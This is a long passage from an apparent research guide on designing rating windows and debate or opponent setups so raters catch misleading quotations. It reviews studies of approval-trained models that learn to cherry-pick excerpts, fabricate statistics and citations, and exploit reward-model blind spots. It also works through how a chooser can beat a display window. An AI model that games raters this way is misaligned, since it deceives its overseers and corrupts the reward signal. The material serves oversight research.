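Excerpts from one source often share a qualification, but they may be at different distances from it. The council's disclaimer covers all three sentences of the manufacturer's case, so a window that included it with each one would keep all three from misleading raters. A window of one sentence on either side shows the disclaimer with "The lamps last fifteen years without repair" but not with the sentence about changing lamps from the pavement. With that window, a chooser can still gain by quoting the sentence furthest from the disclaimer.

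Reach also varies between sources. Suppose that in half of them every qualification is in the same paragraph as its excerpt, and in the other half only 60% are. The paragraph window's average reach is still 80%. Suppose the section window reaches 100% in the first half and 90% in the second, so its average is still 95%. With ten candidates from a single source, the chance of getting through is now 55% for the paragraph and 60% for the section, compared with 90% and 64% in the independent model. In the first kind of source, extra candidates don't help the chooser, and raters notice more of what is in a paragraph than in a section. The case for the section window therefore depends on how much reach varies between sources as well as on its average, so a team that measures F(w) should record which source each case came from.

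A chooser that doesn't know the window's width can do exactly as well as one that does, by always submitting the excerpt with the most distant qualification. If any of the m excerpts has its qualification outside the window, that one does, so keeping the width secret gives no protection against this strategy.

Selecting excerpts this way requires knowing where the qualifications are, and current systems may be much less reliable at it. Suppose a chooser with ten candidates selects this way only some of the time and otherwise picks an excerpt at random. On the table's figures, the section window is the better of the two only if the chooser selects this way in more than about 36% of cases.

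The formula also assumes that selection leaves the noticing rate alone. That is doubtful, because the reward model predicts raters' verdicts, and training on it favours any qualification that raters overlook, near or far. If the chooser could predict perfectly which excerpts a rater would let pass, the rater would catch it only when every candidate failed:

chance of getting through = 1 − (F(w) × r(w))^m

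With ten candidates, this gives 96% for the paragraph and 99.6% for the section. The section window loses its advantage because a long text gives raters more to overlook. Real choosers probably fall somewhere between the two formulas. A wide window helps against selection by distance only if something also keeps raters' attention from becoming predictable.

### Agents that quote to persuade

An early experiment, *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019), measured how far a chosen sentence can move a reader towards a wrong answer. Each option of a multiple-choice question had a software agent, which had to find the sentence in the passage that would most raise a judge model's confidence in that option, right or wrong. Some agents tried every sentence on the judge model, and others learned to predict each sentence's effect.

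Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then took the judge's place and saw the question, the options and the one chosen sentence. The questions came from RACE and DREAM, two sets of English exams for Chinese students. RACE uses written passages and four options per question, while DREAM uses dialogues and three options. For each set, the researchers used 100 questions and collected five human answers for each option an agent defended.

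The table gives the percentage of answers that went to the option the sentence was meant to support. The results are for one of the agents trained to predict the judge.

| What people saw | RACE, right option | RACE, wrong option | DREAM, right option | DREAM, wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| Sentence chosen by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |
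| Sentence chosen by the agent | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |

On RACE, one sentence quoted from the passage roughly doubled how often people picked a given wrong answer. The agent's sentences were about as effective as sentences chosen by people, although the agent had been trained only to influence a model.

On RACE, the sentences helped right answers by 22 points and wrong ones by 15. This is the best argument that selection need not do serious harm. Perez and colleagues told each agent which option to defend, whereas a system that picks its own answer would usually win more approval with the right one. But the 31.1% is an average over three wrong options per question, and a system optimized for approval would tend to pick the most defensible of the three.

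One RACE passage attributes many big fires to carelessness, then mentions a lighted cigarette, a broken bottle on dry grass, and fires that start on their own. When people were asked what causes many big fires and saw only one agent's sentence, they chose that agent's answer. When they saw all four agents' sentences together, they correctly chose carelessness.

Perez and colleagues tested this combined display on both sets of exams. For each RACE question, it showed about three of the passage's 18 sentences. With the best agents, people got 73.2% right, compared with 82.3% for people who read the whole passage and 52.5% for people who saw none of it. On DREAM, the corresponding figures were 83.8%, 93.0% and 43.3%. The extra sentences came from rival agents, not from the text around one excerpt, so the experiment doesn't show what a wider window would do. The choice of sentences also made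 only a modest difference on RACE, where people got 69.7% right when a simple program picked sentences that resembled the question, without favouring any option.

The agents that tested every sentence directly on a judge model were especially good at convincing that model but sometimes less good at convincing people. On RACE, people chose the option that one such agent supported 38.4% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the agent in the table, which had learned to predict the same judge. Perez and colleagues suspect that exhaustive search found sentences that exploited the model's quirks but didn't persuade people. A chooser trained hard against a reward model could likewise come to choose excerpts that fool only the reward model. Those excerpts are easier to catch, because a human rater who checks them will object.

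### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model for approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects human raters. They used *QuALITY* questions, with the choices reduced to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it, and could quote from the story.

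The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a small model from 2023, with two different rewards. One reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this kind of question. The other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies.

The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each saw the question, the whole passage and the model's argument on the screen, and had three minutes to decide. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The researchers had already dropped applicants who tended to agree blindly with the model.

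| Reward used in training | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | All evaluation errors before | All evaluation errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| General preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

The false positive rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't reduce their effort either, since they used the full three minutes in both conditions. The model's accuracy barely improved.

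These evaluators had a whole-source window, with a reach of 100%, but only three minutes to use it. At 238 words a minute, that is enough to read about 700 words of a 4,000-word text. Training couldn't teach the model to leave qualifications outside the window, yet the share of wrong answers the evaluators caught still fell from 59% to 35% with the task-specific reward. This resembles the second formula more than the first, because the model became better at getting wrong answers accepted even though the evaluators had the whole source.

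It is unclear how much of this came from the choice of excerpts, because Wen and colleagues describe several causes without counting how often each occurred: cherry-picked passages, invented evidence, arguments that consistently defended one wrong answer, and subtle errors about cause and effect. In one case, the trained model's fabricated statistics convinced an evaluator of a wrong answer about open-access journals. A word-for-word check would have blocked invented quotations but passed cherry-picked ones, which caused difficulty even for evaluators who tried to check them against the story. The model also cherry-picked before training, but less convincingly.

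The experiment didn't vary the window, so it can't show whether a narrower display would have done better or worse. It also has a disputed flaw that concerns the reward model's input.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that neither reward model received the story. Each received only the question, the two options and the argument, so the only source text it saw was whatever the argument quoted. For the model in training, the code cut each story to about 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer. When a model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise it, training can improve little except the model's persuasiveness.

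Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but they used the newer Llama 3.1, had it give its reasoning before its answer, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%. When they withheld the story again but kept the rest of the new set-up, accuracy hardly rose above chance. It also didn't fall as the reward rose, though it had fallen when they reran the original experiment, so the newer model or the reasoning step must account for part of the difference.

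In a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique, Wen's team defend the missing story as deliberate. Raters with little time can't check every answer against a long text, and the team wanted the reward model to have the same limitation. That is a fair description of much real rating work, including GopherCite's. But the team's evaluators did have the story, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for, and the cut to 482 tokens limited the answering model too.

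The replication included no human raters, so nobody knows whether the false positive rate would still have risen with the full story in training. Even if it had, a more accurate model would have given raters fewer wrong answers to accept. If raters accepted 70.2% of wrong answers in both cases, they would accept about 35 wrong answers in every 100 answers from a model that is wrong half the time, and about 20 from one that is wrong 28% of the time. The replication also gave the full text to both the reward model and the answering model, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from each.

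*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base models with further-trained versions on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained versions but not in the base models. A simple preference model, given only surface features of the citations, ranked the further-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. Naboulsi calls reward hacking possible but unproven, since the study didn't change any reward and the models may just have been following the instruction to cite. Like the debate judges' response to extra snippets, the preference model's bias toward more citations is a reason to fix the number of excerpts per answer in a rating task.

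### What proof systems add

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a judge sees only fragments that someone else selects. Two agents name different digits for the same handwritten image, then take turns revealing single pixels to a classifier, which decides between them. The agents can't alter a pixel, just as someone whose quotations are checked can't alter a word, but they can choose pixels that suit their case. For example, a pixel on the stem of a 9 would also fit a 4.

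The classifier alone was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. When two competing agents chose the pixels, it was right 85.2% and 88.9% of the time. Without the agents, two more pixels added 11 percentage points, while letting the agents choose the four pixels added 37. In this game, who selected the evidence mattered far more than how much of it the judge saw. The judge was a small program and the evidence had no negations or hedges, so the comparison suggests that selection also matters more than quantity in rating tasks, but not by how much.

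Irving and colleagues express the difference between one chooser and two in logical terms, where H(q, x) = 1 means that the judge accepts claim q after seeing evidence x. With a single chooser, the claim succeeds if H(q, x) = 1 for some x, so one misleading excerpt among thousands is enough. If an opponent can respond, some x must still persuade the judge to accept the claim after every possible reply y.

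Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, define two measures of this idea. A judge, Arthur, sees one feature of an item, such as a patch of an image, and must name the item's class or answer "Don't know!". The feature may come from Merlin, who wants Arthur to be right, or from Morgana, who wants him to be wrong, and Arthur isn't told which. Completeness is the share of items that Arthur classifies correctly with Merlin's features. Soundness is the share for which Morgana can't get him to name a wrong class.

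Soundness is a much stricter measure than the average noticing rate. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) defines it so that an item outside the class counts towards soundness only if Arthur rejects every piece of evidence the item could supply. For quotations, this means a false claim is safe only if raters would reject every excerpt available for it. If each of ten excerpts has an independent 90% chance of being rejected, only 35% of false claims are safe (the second formula above with F × r = 0.9). A rating process can therefore look good on randomly chosen excerpts and fail against selected ones.

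In the theory, honest choosers adapt too. If Arthur starts answering "Don't know!" to ambiguous features, Merlin does better by sending clear ones. Likewise, raters who refuse any excerpt that doesn't show who is speaking would give an honest system a reason to quote the sentence that introduces the speaker. But Wäldchen and colleagues point out that for many tasks, no strategy is perfectly complete and sound when the evidence has to be short. With a narrow window, some true claims and some false ones will look the same however careful the rater is.

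High scores on both measures don't guarantee that each piece of evidence is informative. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of 14 images in two classes. In the first class, six images show a single fruit each. In the second, one image shows all six fruits. Fish follow the same pattern with the classes swapped. Each fruit appears once in each class, so seeing one doesn't help identify the class. Yet if Arthur takes any fruit as a sign of the first class and any fish as a sign of the second, he fails on only two of the 14 images. Misleading excerpts could cluster in the same way. If one long polemic supplies most of them, the average over sources will look good even though excerpts of that type are worthless as evidence.

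This effect can be no larger than the largest number of features in any one item. For text, that number depends on the quoting rules. A source of 250 sentences contains 747 possible excerpts of one to three consecutive sentences. Cutting the same source in advance into overlapping ten-sentence passages, like those at TREC, gives only 49 passages. Limiting the chooser to these passages lowers m, but most sentences belong to two passages, so the chooser can still cite whichever one leaves out the qualification. The chooser doesn't have this option when software centres the window on the excerpt.

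Wäldchen proves that, given standard conjectures, exploiting these clusters across a whole dataset is computationally hard in the worst case, even to approximate. The result is about a chooser and a judge who collude to exchange uninformative evidence while keeping their scores high, and Wäldchen warns that it doesn't rule out deceptive selection. It is little reassurance for a team with honest raters, because a system can try all 250 sentences of a source.

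### Making distant qualifications count

Varying the window at random does little on its own against a chooser that prefers the most distant qualification. With ten candidates, such a chooser has a 90% chance of quoting a passage whose qualification raters don't see if they are shown a paragraph, and a 64% chance if they are shown a section. Showing each half the time gives a 77% chance, so showing the section every time would be better. Random widths do work against a chooser that relies on qualifications just outside a familiar window, for instance by quoting passages whose disclaimer is always in the previous paragraph.

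If the random widths include the whole source, raters have some chance of finding any qualification in it, however far from the quote. But showing a 5,000-word source in one judgment out of 20 raises the average time per judgment from 75 seconds, with a paragraph window, to about 137 seconds. If raters notice 30% of the qualifications in a whole source, they would find a distant one in only 1.5% of judgments.

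Rare exposure can still deter if it costs the chooser enough. Suppose an approval earns one point in training, an ordinary rejection earns nothing, and an exposed out-of-context quotation loses P points. Let c be the chance of exposure and h the chance that raters approve an honest excerpt instead. The honest excerpt then pays better when:

P > (1 − c − h) / c

These figures assume that h is 50%. With ten candidates and a section window, c is about 36%, and a penalty of 0.4 points is enough. With a paragraph window, c is about 10%, and the penalty has to exceed 4 points. If only the occasional whole-source judgment can expose the quotation, c is 1.5%, and the penalty has to exceed 32 points.

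Penalties that large make false accusations more harmful. If raters wrongly report a share f of honest excerpts as out of context, the denominator becomes c − f. With f at 5%, the paragraph window needs a penalty of nearly 9 points, and once f reaches c, no penalty works. False reports can easily happen, since most of the direct quotations that Worledge and colleagues' annotators marked as failing were in fact sound. A second person should therefore confirm each report against the full source before the penalty applies.

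Neither measure will work if the reward model's input leaves out the relevant text. GopherCite's reward model was given only the excerpt. If raters had seen a paragraph and rejected the collision claim, the model would have been trained on a confident sentence with a negative label and nothing in its input to explain that label. It might have learned to score sentences about collisions lower. A reward model's input should include at least the text the raters see, and it can include the whole source even when most raters don't see it, because processing the extra text takes little compute.

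That makes it practical to train the reward model on a smaller number of judgments made with the full source, which is the most direct remedy. Wen and colleagues came close to the ideal case by training a version of their model on the answer key itself. Its accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the approval-based rewards. However, its explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to answer that they weren't sure. Because this reward didn't depend on the evidence, the result doesn't show that a model would learn to quote fairly. For that, the label has to record whether the full source supports the claim the excerpt is meant to back.

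At $16 an hour, one full reading of a 5,000-word source plus a verdict costs about $5.80. The task-specific reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned from 8,525 examples, which would cost about $49,000 to label this way. If raters judged ten claims for each source they read, the cost would fall to about 76 cents per claim, or $6,500 in total. Cutting the reading time instead would defeat the purpose of showing raters the whole source. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also had the whole passage, but with three minutes each, they accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers.

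## Deciding who may extend the window: the rater, an opponent or a program

Designers have to choose a fixed window before anyone knows where the missing words are. The alternative is to start with a small window and let the rater, an opponent who wants the answer rejected, or a program that has processed the whole source extend it. A rater usually can't tell that anything is missing, but an opponent or a program can search the source for what was left out.

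### When raters ask for more

The simplest version gives the rater a button that shows the next paragraph, or opens the source with the excerpt highlighted, as the clickable snippets did in the 90-second debate study. The button adds time only when someone presses it, but people reading for their own purposes rarely open sources. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) counted about one click on a reference for every 300 page views in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*. Paid raters presumably click more often, since checking is their job, but even a careful rater has no particular reason to click when shown an excerpt like the collision sentence.

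Letting raters extend the window doesn't help much if they do it at random. Suppose raters with a paragraph window open the rest of the source in a random 10% of judgments, spend two minutes there, and notice half of the qualifications it contains. With the invented rates from the errors-per-hour table, the share of errors they catch rises from 72% to 73%, but the average judgment takes 87 seconds instead of 75, so they catch 1.5 errors an hour instead of 1.7.

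A persistent rater can do better, as in one session from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The judge couldn't open the story and had to question a consultant, an expert who defends one assigned answer whether or not it is right. The question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body doctors have adapted to another planet. The consultant argued for the wrong answer, superhuman powers, and quoted the words "advantages of changeling bodies were greater".

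In one case reported by Michael and colleagues, a judge kept asking a consultant for the text around a quotation, eventually by position number. In the sixth turn, the consultant quoted a law that let convicts go free sooner if they worked as changelings. That passage begins about 20 words after the original quotation, so a window of a few sentences on either side would have shown it immediately. The judge chose the right answer, which was about labor and shorter sentences, but the paper calls this success atypical.

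### Ranking sentences so that readers can stop early

A button can also reveal the most useful sentence instead of the next one on the page. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had a language model pick the sentence that bears most directly on a claim, then the best addition to it, and so on through the source. Readers see the first sentence and press "show next sentence" until they can judge the claim.

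Five people with a computer-science background tried this on 100 claims, using GPT-4o's ranking. For comparison, they also judged claims with a set of sentences that the model had selected, shown all at once with no way to get more.

| | Ranked, one at a time | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdicts | 1% | 3% |
| "Can't decide" | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

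Nearly all of the improvement came from people being able to reach a verdict. Wrong verdicts were rare in both conditions, so the study provides little evidence about false positives. Some of the benefit may have come from the button itself, since readers of the fixed set had no way to see anything it left out.

The stopping rule is the weak point for out-of-context quotations, because readers stop when the evidence seems sufficient, and a good misleading excerpt seems sufficient straight away. For the claim that collisions fell by a third, a ranking would probably put the council's sentence saying so first, and many readers would never reach the correction. Alt and colleagues inspected samples of their benchmark to confirm that the evidence for each claim did not contradict itself, so their readers were unlikely to meet such a case. A safer version would show the strongest sentence for the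 claim and the strongest against it side by side, and accept a verdict only after the rater has seen both.

The model would still have to find that second sentence. Alt and colleagues score a ranking 1 if it gives the reader enough evidence as early as possible, and 0.5 if the reader needs one more sentence. GPT-4o averaged 0.94 when one sentence was enough to judge the claim, 0.73 when two were needed, and 0.51 when three or more were needed. Exposing the collision claim takes two sentences, the one with the figure and the one correcting it. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 did better overall, and more recent models may do better still.

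### An opponent who has read the source

An opponent has a reason to look for the missing line and can quote it from anywhere in the source. It would only have to quote "the council has not checked any of it" against the payback claim, which takes about two seconds to read.

Michael and colleagues tested how much an opponent helps. They used hard *QuALITY* questions about science fiction stories, leaving out those that people who had read the full story thought could be answered from a sentence or two. In a debate, one person defended the right answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one. In a consultancy, the judge heard from one consultant, who defended the wrong answer half the time. The judges never saw the full story.

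Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 (about 40 words) could be quotations. Software highlighted the quoted text in yellow to show that it was word for word. Consultants had twice these limits, so judges could see the same amount of quoted text per round in both formats. Judges decided when to stop. They scored higher for accurate confidence and slightly lower for each extra round.

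The debaters and judges were 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
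| New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |

Judges of human consultancies saw more of the story than judges of human debates (5.8% against 3.5%) but scored ten points lower. This suggests that more quotations are of limited use when the person choosing them wants to mislead. It doesn't show that the extra text hurt the judges, because those who were unsure kept asking for more. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Michael and colleagues added the consultancies partway through the project, with a somewhat different group of people.

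With GPT-4, the opponent made no detectable difference. The model quoted less than half as much as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 60% when a human did. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the human results are probably the better guide to a system that can argue well for a wrong answer.

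The researchers also sorted the judges' mistakes, about 25 in each human format, by cause. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. This figure is the closest any of these experiments comes to a count of errors caused by missing context, although the missing evidence could be any relevant part of the story, not just a negation, hedge or attribution.

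### One misleading quotation, with and without an opponent

Michael and colleagues print a debate and a consultancy on the same question, chosen to illustrate how the two formats differ. In the story, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells arms to two Cubans. The judge has to decide whether Pashkov wants the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans or plans to use them as scapegoats. The second answer is correct. In both sessions, the person defending the wrong answer relied on Pashkov's remark to the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

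In the debate, the opponent quoted a later passage in which Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car, and then a report that someone had found it there. The judge finished 99% sure of the right answer. The two quoted passages come roughly 1,300 and 3,000 words after the misleading remark, so even an 800-word section window around the remark would have shown neither.

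In the consultancy, the judge asked for the best evidence on the other side, then for the beginning and end of the story. The consultant mentioned that the police had arrested the Cubans, but called the scapegoat theory a "tough sell" and never quoted the passage with the car. After 11 turns, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and said that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

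Most rating tasks are more like the consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares the consultancy to the situation of anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. One important difference is that a real system isn't assigned the wrong answer half the time.

### Results with stronger AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find an advantage for debate with AI debaters. They also used hard *QuALITY* questions and hid the story from the judges. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and for each turn the software generated 16 arguments and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers. A full session contained at most 900 words of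 argument, which take just under four minutes to read.

A tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word and unverified if it didn't, and judges were instructed to trust only the verified ones. Like GopherCite's assurance, this label rules out invented quotations but not misleading ones, which the opponent in a debate is supposed to expose.

A judge who sees only the most persuasive of several arguments is in the situation described in the previous section, where a system picks the excerpt most likely to win approval. Khan and colleagues varied the strength of this selection with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Stronger selection made the judge less accurate with a lone consultant but more accurate with two debaters. It helped both debaters, but it helped the one with the right answer more.

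In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found something similar when they trained a small Llama 3 model to win debates against copies of itself. A model judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. They found no such benefit from training consultants to persuade the judge.

In a variant called "double consultancy", the judge read one consultant's case for each answer, but neither consultant saw the other's. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. An opponent may therefore help more by choosing a second set of quotations than by rebutting the first case. If so, a rating team could get most of the benefit of a debate by showing the best excerpt against an answer beside the excerpt for it.

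The newer evidence is more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debates to 57.6% afterwards. On related topics, it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence of a real improvement. Weaker AI judges did not benefit in the same way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues, who tested several oversight methods and found that debate held up best, although every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

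### What an opponent adds to a paragraph window

None of these experiments combined an opponent with a fixed window, but a calculation with invented rates gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose raters see the paragraph window from the errors-per-hour table, an opponent finds and quotes 60% of the qualifications outside it, and raters act on 90% of those quotations. The raters would then catch about 83% of accidental errors, compared with 72% without the opponent.

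The benefit of letting an opponent extend the window depends on how often it objects. If it adds ten seconds of reading to every judgment, the number of errors raters catch per hour barely changes. That number rises from 1.7 to about 2.0 if the opponent objects in only one judgment in ten. In most rating tasks, the answer is usually sound, so the opponent needs to be able to stay silent. It should earn a reward when its objection is valid and a penalty when it isn't.

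The opponent helps far more against a system that selects its excerpts. When the system chooses from ten candidates, the opponent raises the share of misleading excerpts that raters catch from about 10% to about 58%, because it can extend the window to a distant qualification. This assumes that the system can't predict which qualifications the opponent will miss.

### How opponents fail

Opponents can miss the decisive line, or find it and not use it. Michael and colleagues reviewed the mistakes in human debates and judged that the honest debater had left out important evidence in 46% of them. Those debaters were experienced and had read only a short story. An opponent would have a harder time searching a 200-page report.

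Raters can also ignore the opponent. In 38% of the debate mistakes, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Requiring a second round would prevent judges from stopping that early but would take longer.

The opponent can also quote misleadingly. In a sample debate from Arnesen and colleagues, the question is why a family is travelling together. One debater quotes a character who wants to build up a community and have many children, and the other quotes the grandfather on the hundred million dollars he made. Both quotations are genuine, and each debater accuses the other of misreading them. A judge with no surrounding text can only guess who is right. The opponent's quotation therefore needs a window at least as wide as the original excerpt's, and the first side needs a chance to reply.

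Even an honest opponent may mislead the rater. In 8% of the debate mistakes, the debater with the right answer had said something false and the other side had exposed it. A rater who then distrusts everything that debater says may reject a good quotation.

### Completing a quotation in court and in debating contests

Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 106, when one party introduces part of a statement, the other party can require as much of the rest as the court ought in fairness to consider at the same time. The rule sets no maximum distance between the two parts. It also lets the missing part come in immediately, before the first part leaves a false impression. A rating screen should likewise show the opponent's quotation before the rater gives a verdict, since raters in the 2020 translation campaign rarely changed a score they had already given.

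Judges in competitive debating can also see the omitted words. The US National Speech and Debate Association lets debaters skip words when they read a quotation aloud, but the written copy must include those words so that opponents and judges can check them. Its rules treat deleting a "not" as distortion. They also forbid presenting a view as the author's own when the author raised it only to argue against it, which a short excerpt easily hides. Debaters can lose the round for breaking these rules, but a system that misquotes to a rater is often not penalized.

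### Letting a program look for the missing lines

A program can do part of an opponent's job without arguing. One way to set it up is:

1. A language model reads the answer and the excerpt and decides whether the excerpt appears to support the answer.
2. The model reads the whole source and decides again.
3. If the two verdicts differ, it copies out the lines that changed its mind.
4. Ordinary software confirms that those lines are in the source, word for word, and displays them beside the excerpt.

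For the collision claim, the rater would see the excerpt next to the sentence saying that the figure was provisional and later showed no fall, and would still make the decision. Because the software checks the copied lines, the model can't invent a qualification, though it can pick an irrelevant one.

Such a program is most likely to fail at the second step. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested five open models on claims that a block of evidence either supported or refuted. They placed the evidence at 11 depths in unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas and varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer and was usually lowest when the evidence was somewhere in the middle.

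Accuracy could drop sharply as the text got longer. On one set of claims, with the evidence about 70% of the way through, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was right 83% of the time with 2,000 tokens of text and 64% of the time with 8,000, roughly the length of a 5,000-word source. When the evidence came first, length made almost no difference. Accuracy declined steadily for all but the two Qwen3 models, which did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. The larger Qwen3 model was the most stable of the five models.

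These were open models from 2024 and 2025, and the best current ones may lose much less accuracy. The researchers also kept all the evidence together, whereas checking a quotation's context means connecting the excerpt with a line that may be pages away. Real surrounding text is about the same subject as the excerpt, which could make the important line harder to pick out than the evidence was among facts about llamas.

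A team could avoid long inputs by having the program check one section at a time, repeating the answer and excerpt with each. But each check adds a chance of a false alarm. If the program wrongly flags 2% of sections, about 13% of sound quotations from a seven-section source will come with an irrelevant warning. Splitting the source can also separate a remark from the text needed to understand it.

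Raters may also rely too much on the program. If it flags nothing, they may assume nothing is wrong and read the paragraph less carefully. Suppose the program covers only the text outside the paragraph and does as well there as the opponent in the earlier calculation. Raters would lose the whole gain if their noticing rate inside the paragraph fell from 90% to below about 77%. A message such as "No conflicting lines found" is therefore risky. It would be safer to leave the space blank and tell raters that the program misses some cases.

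If the team uses the same program during training, the answering system may learn to choose excerpts whose qualifications the program overlooks. A different model from the one that wrote the answer is less likely to overlook the same qualifications. The team should also have people check some unflagged quotations against the full source, since raters' ordinary verdicts won't show what both they and the program missed.

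### Rewriting the excerpt so that it stands alone

A program can also put the context into the excerpt itself. *Decontextualization* (Choi and colleagues, 2021) defines this task as rewriting a sentence so that readers can understand it without its surroundings, while keeping its meaning. In the lithium example from the citation guidelines, the program would replace "These uses" in "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production" with the names of the uses. The rater would then read a few extra words instead of another sentence.

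This works well for a "he" or "these uses" that refers to something off the screen. It helps much less with a claim that the source later takes back. A rewriter could turn the collision excerpt into "Collisions on Harbour Road fell by a third in the first year after the council replaced the lamps", which is clearer than the original but no less misleading. Raters may also have less reason to read on because the new version looks more complete. To avoid misleading them, the rewriter would have to add the council's correction, which goes beyond explaining what the sentence means.

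Attributions are a borderline case. A careful rewriter could begin the payback excerpt with "According to the manufacturer", but only if its input included the previous paragraph, which the rater's narrow window leaves out.

Rewriting also gives up the guarantee that the words come from the source. A small mistake, such as attaching "he" to the wrong person, would look like part of the evidence. Rewriting may also slow raters down, as paraphrasing did for Worledge and colleagues' annotators. Putting every added word in square brackets would solve part of the accuracy problem, because software could still match the rest against the source and raters could see which words to check. The original sentence should also stay on the screen so that raters can check the added words against it.

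## Testing a window before adopting it

The noticing rates in the earlier worked examples are invented. A team can measure its own rates by mixing sound quotations with ones it knows to be out of context, then showing the same set to different raters in different displays. The pilot below takes about 150 hours of rating, plus time to assemble the quotations.

### Collecting the quotations

The best out-of-context examples are those the team found while measuring F(w), because they come from the system that raters will judge. If there are too few, the team can add examples from other collections.

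The largest set comes from *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which released 761,495 citations by ten AI models that search the web. Each citation includes the model's sentences and the text of the cited page. An AI judge sorted the citations into five grades of faithfulness, and two are useful here. One covers claims that leave out a critical qualifier, and the other covers claims that make a hedged statement unconditional or reverse it. (A third grade, "misattributed", means that the page offers only tangential evidence, not that an attribution was lost.) The judge agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 200, but only 20 of those came from each of the two useful grades, so a person should check every case. Because the claims are the models' own sentences, the team also has to find the passage that each one distorts and cut its own excerpt.

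Kamoi and colleagues collected Wikipedia claims together with the whole cited page, and annotators marked the unsupported words in some of the partly supported claims. Many of these claims only add a detail, such as that a bus service was "privately" run, so the team would have to pick out those that the page weakens or contradicts. For medical systems, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) covers 46 studies that checked 32,000 references, and those studies are a good place to look for real misrepresentations.

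The two people who label each quotation should practise together first. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes training two journalism students to recognise Korean headline quotes that changed the speaker's meaning. The students needed eight rounds of labelling and discussion over two weeks to reach near-perfect agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93). The training procedure is suitable for this pilot, but the examples aren't, because the researchers excluded headlines that matched the article word for word.

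Labelling can cost more than the rating itself. The graduate students who annotated for Hirsch and colleagues earned $35 an hour and took about 10 minutes per item. At that rate, two readings of 500 quotations would cost about $5,800.

### Making artificial examples without giving them away

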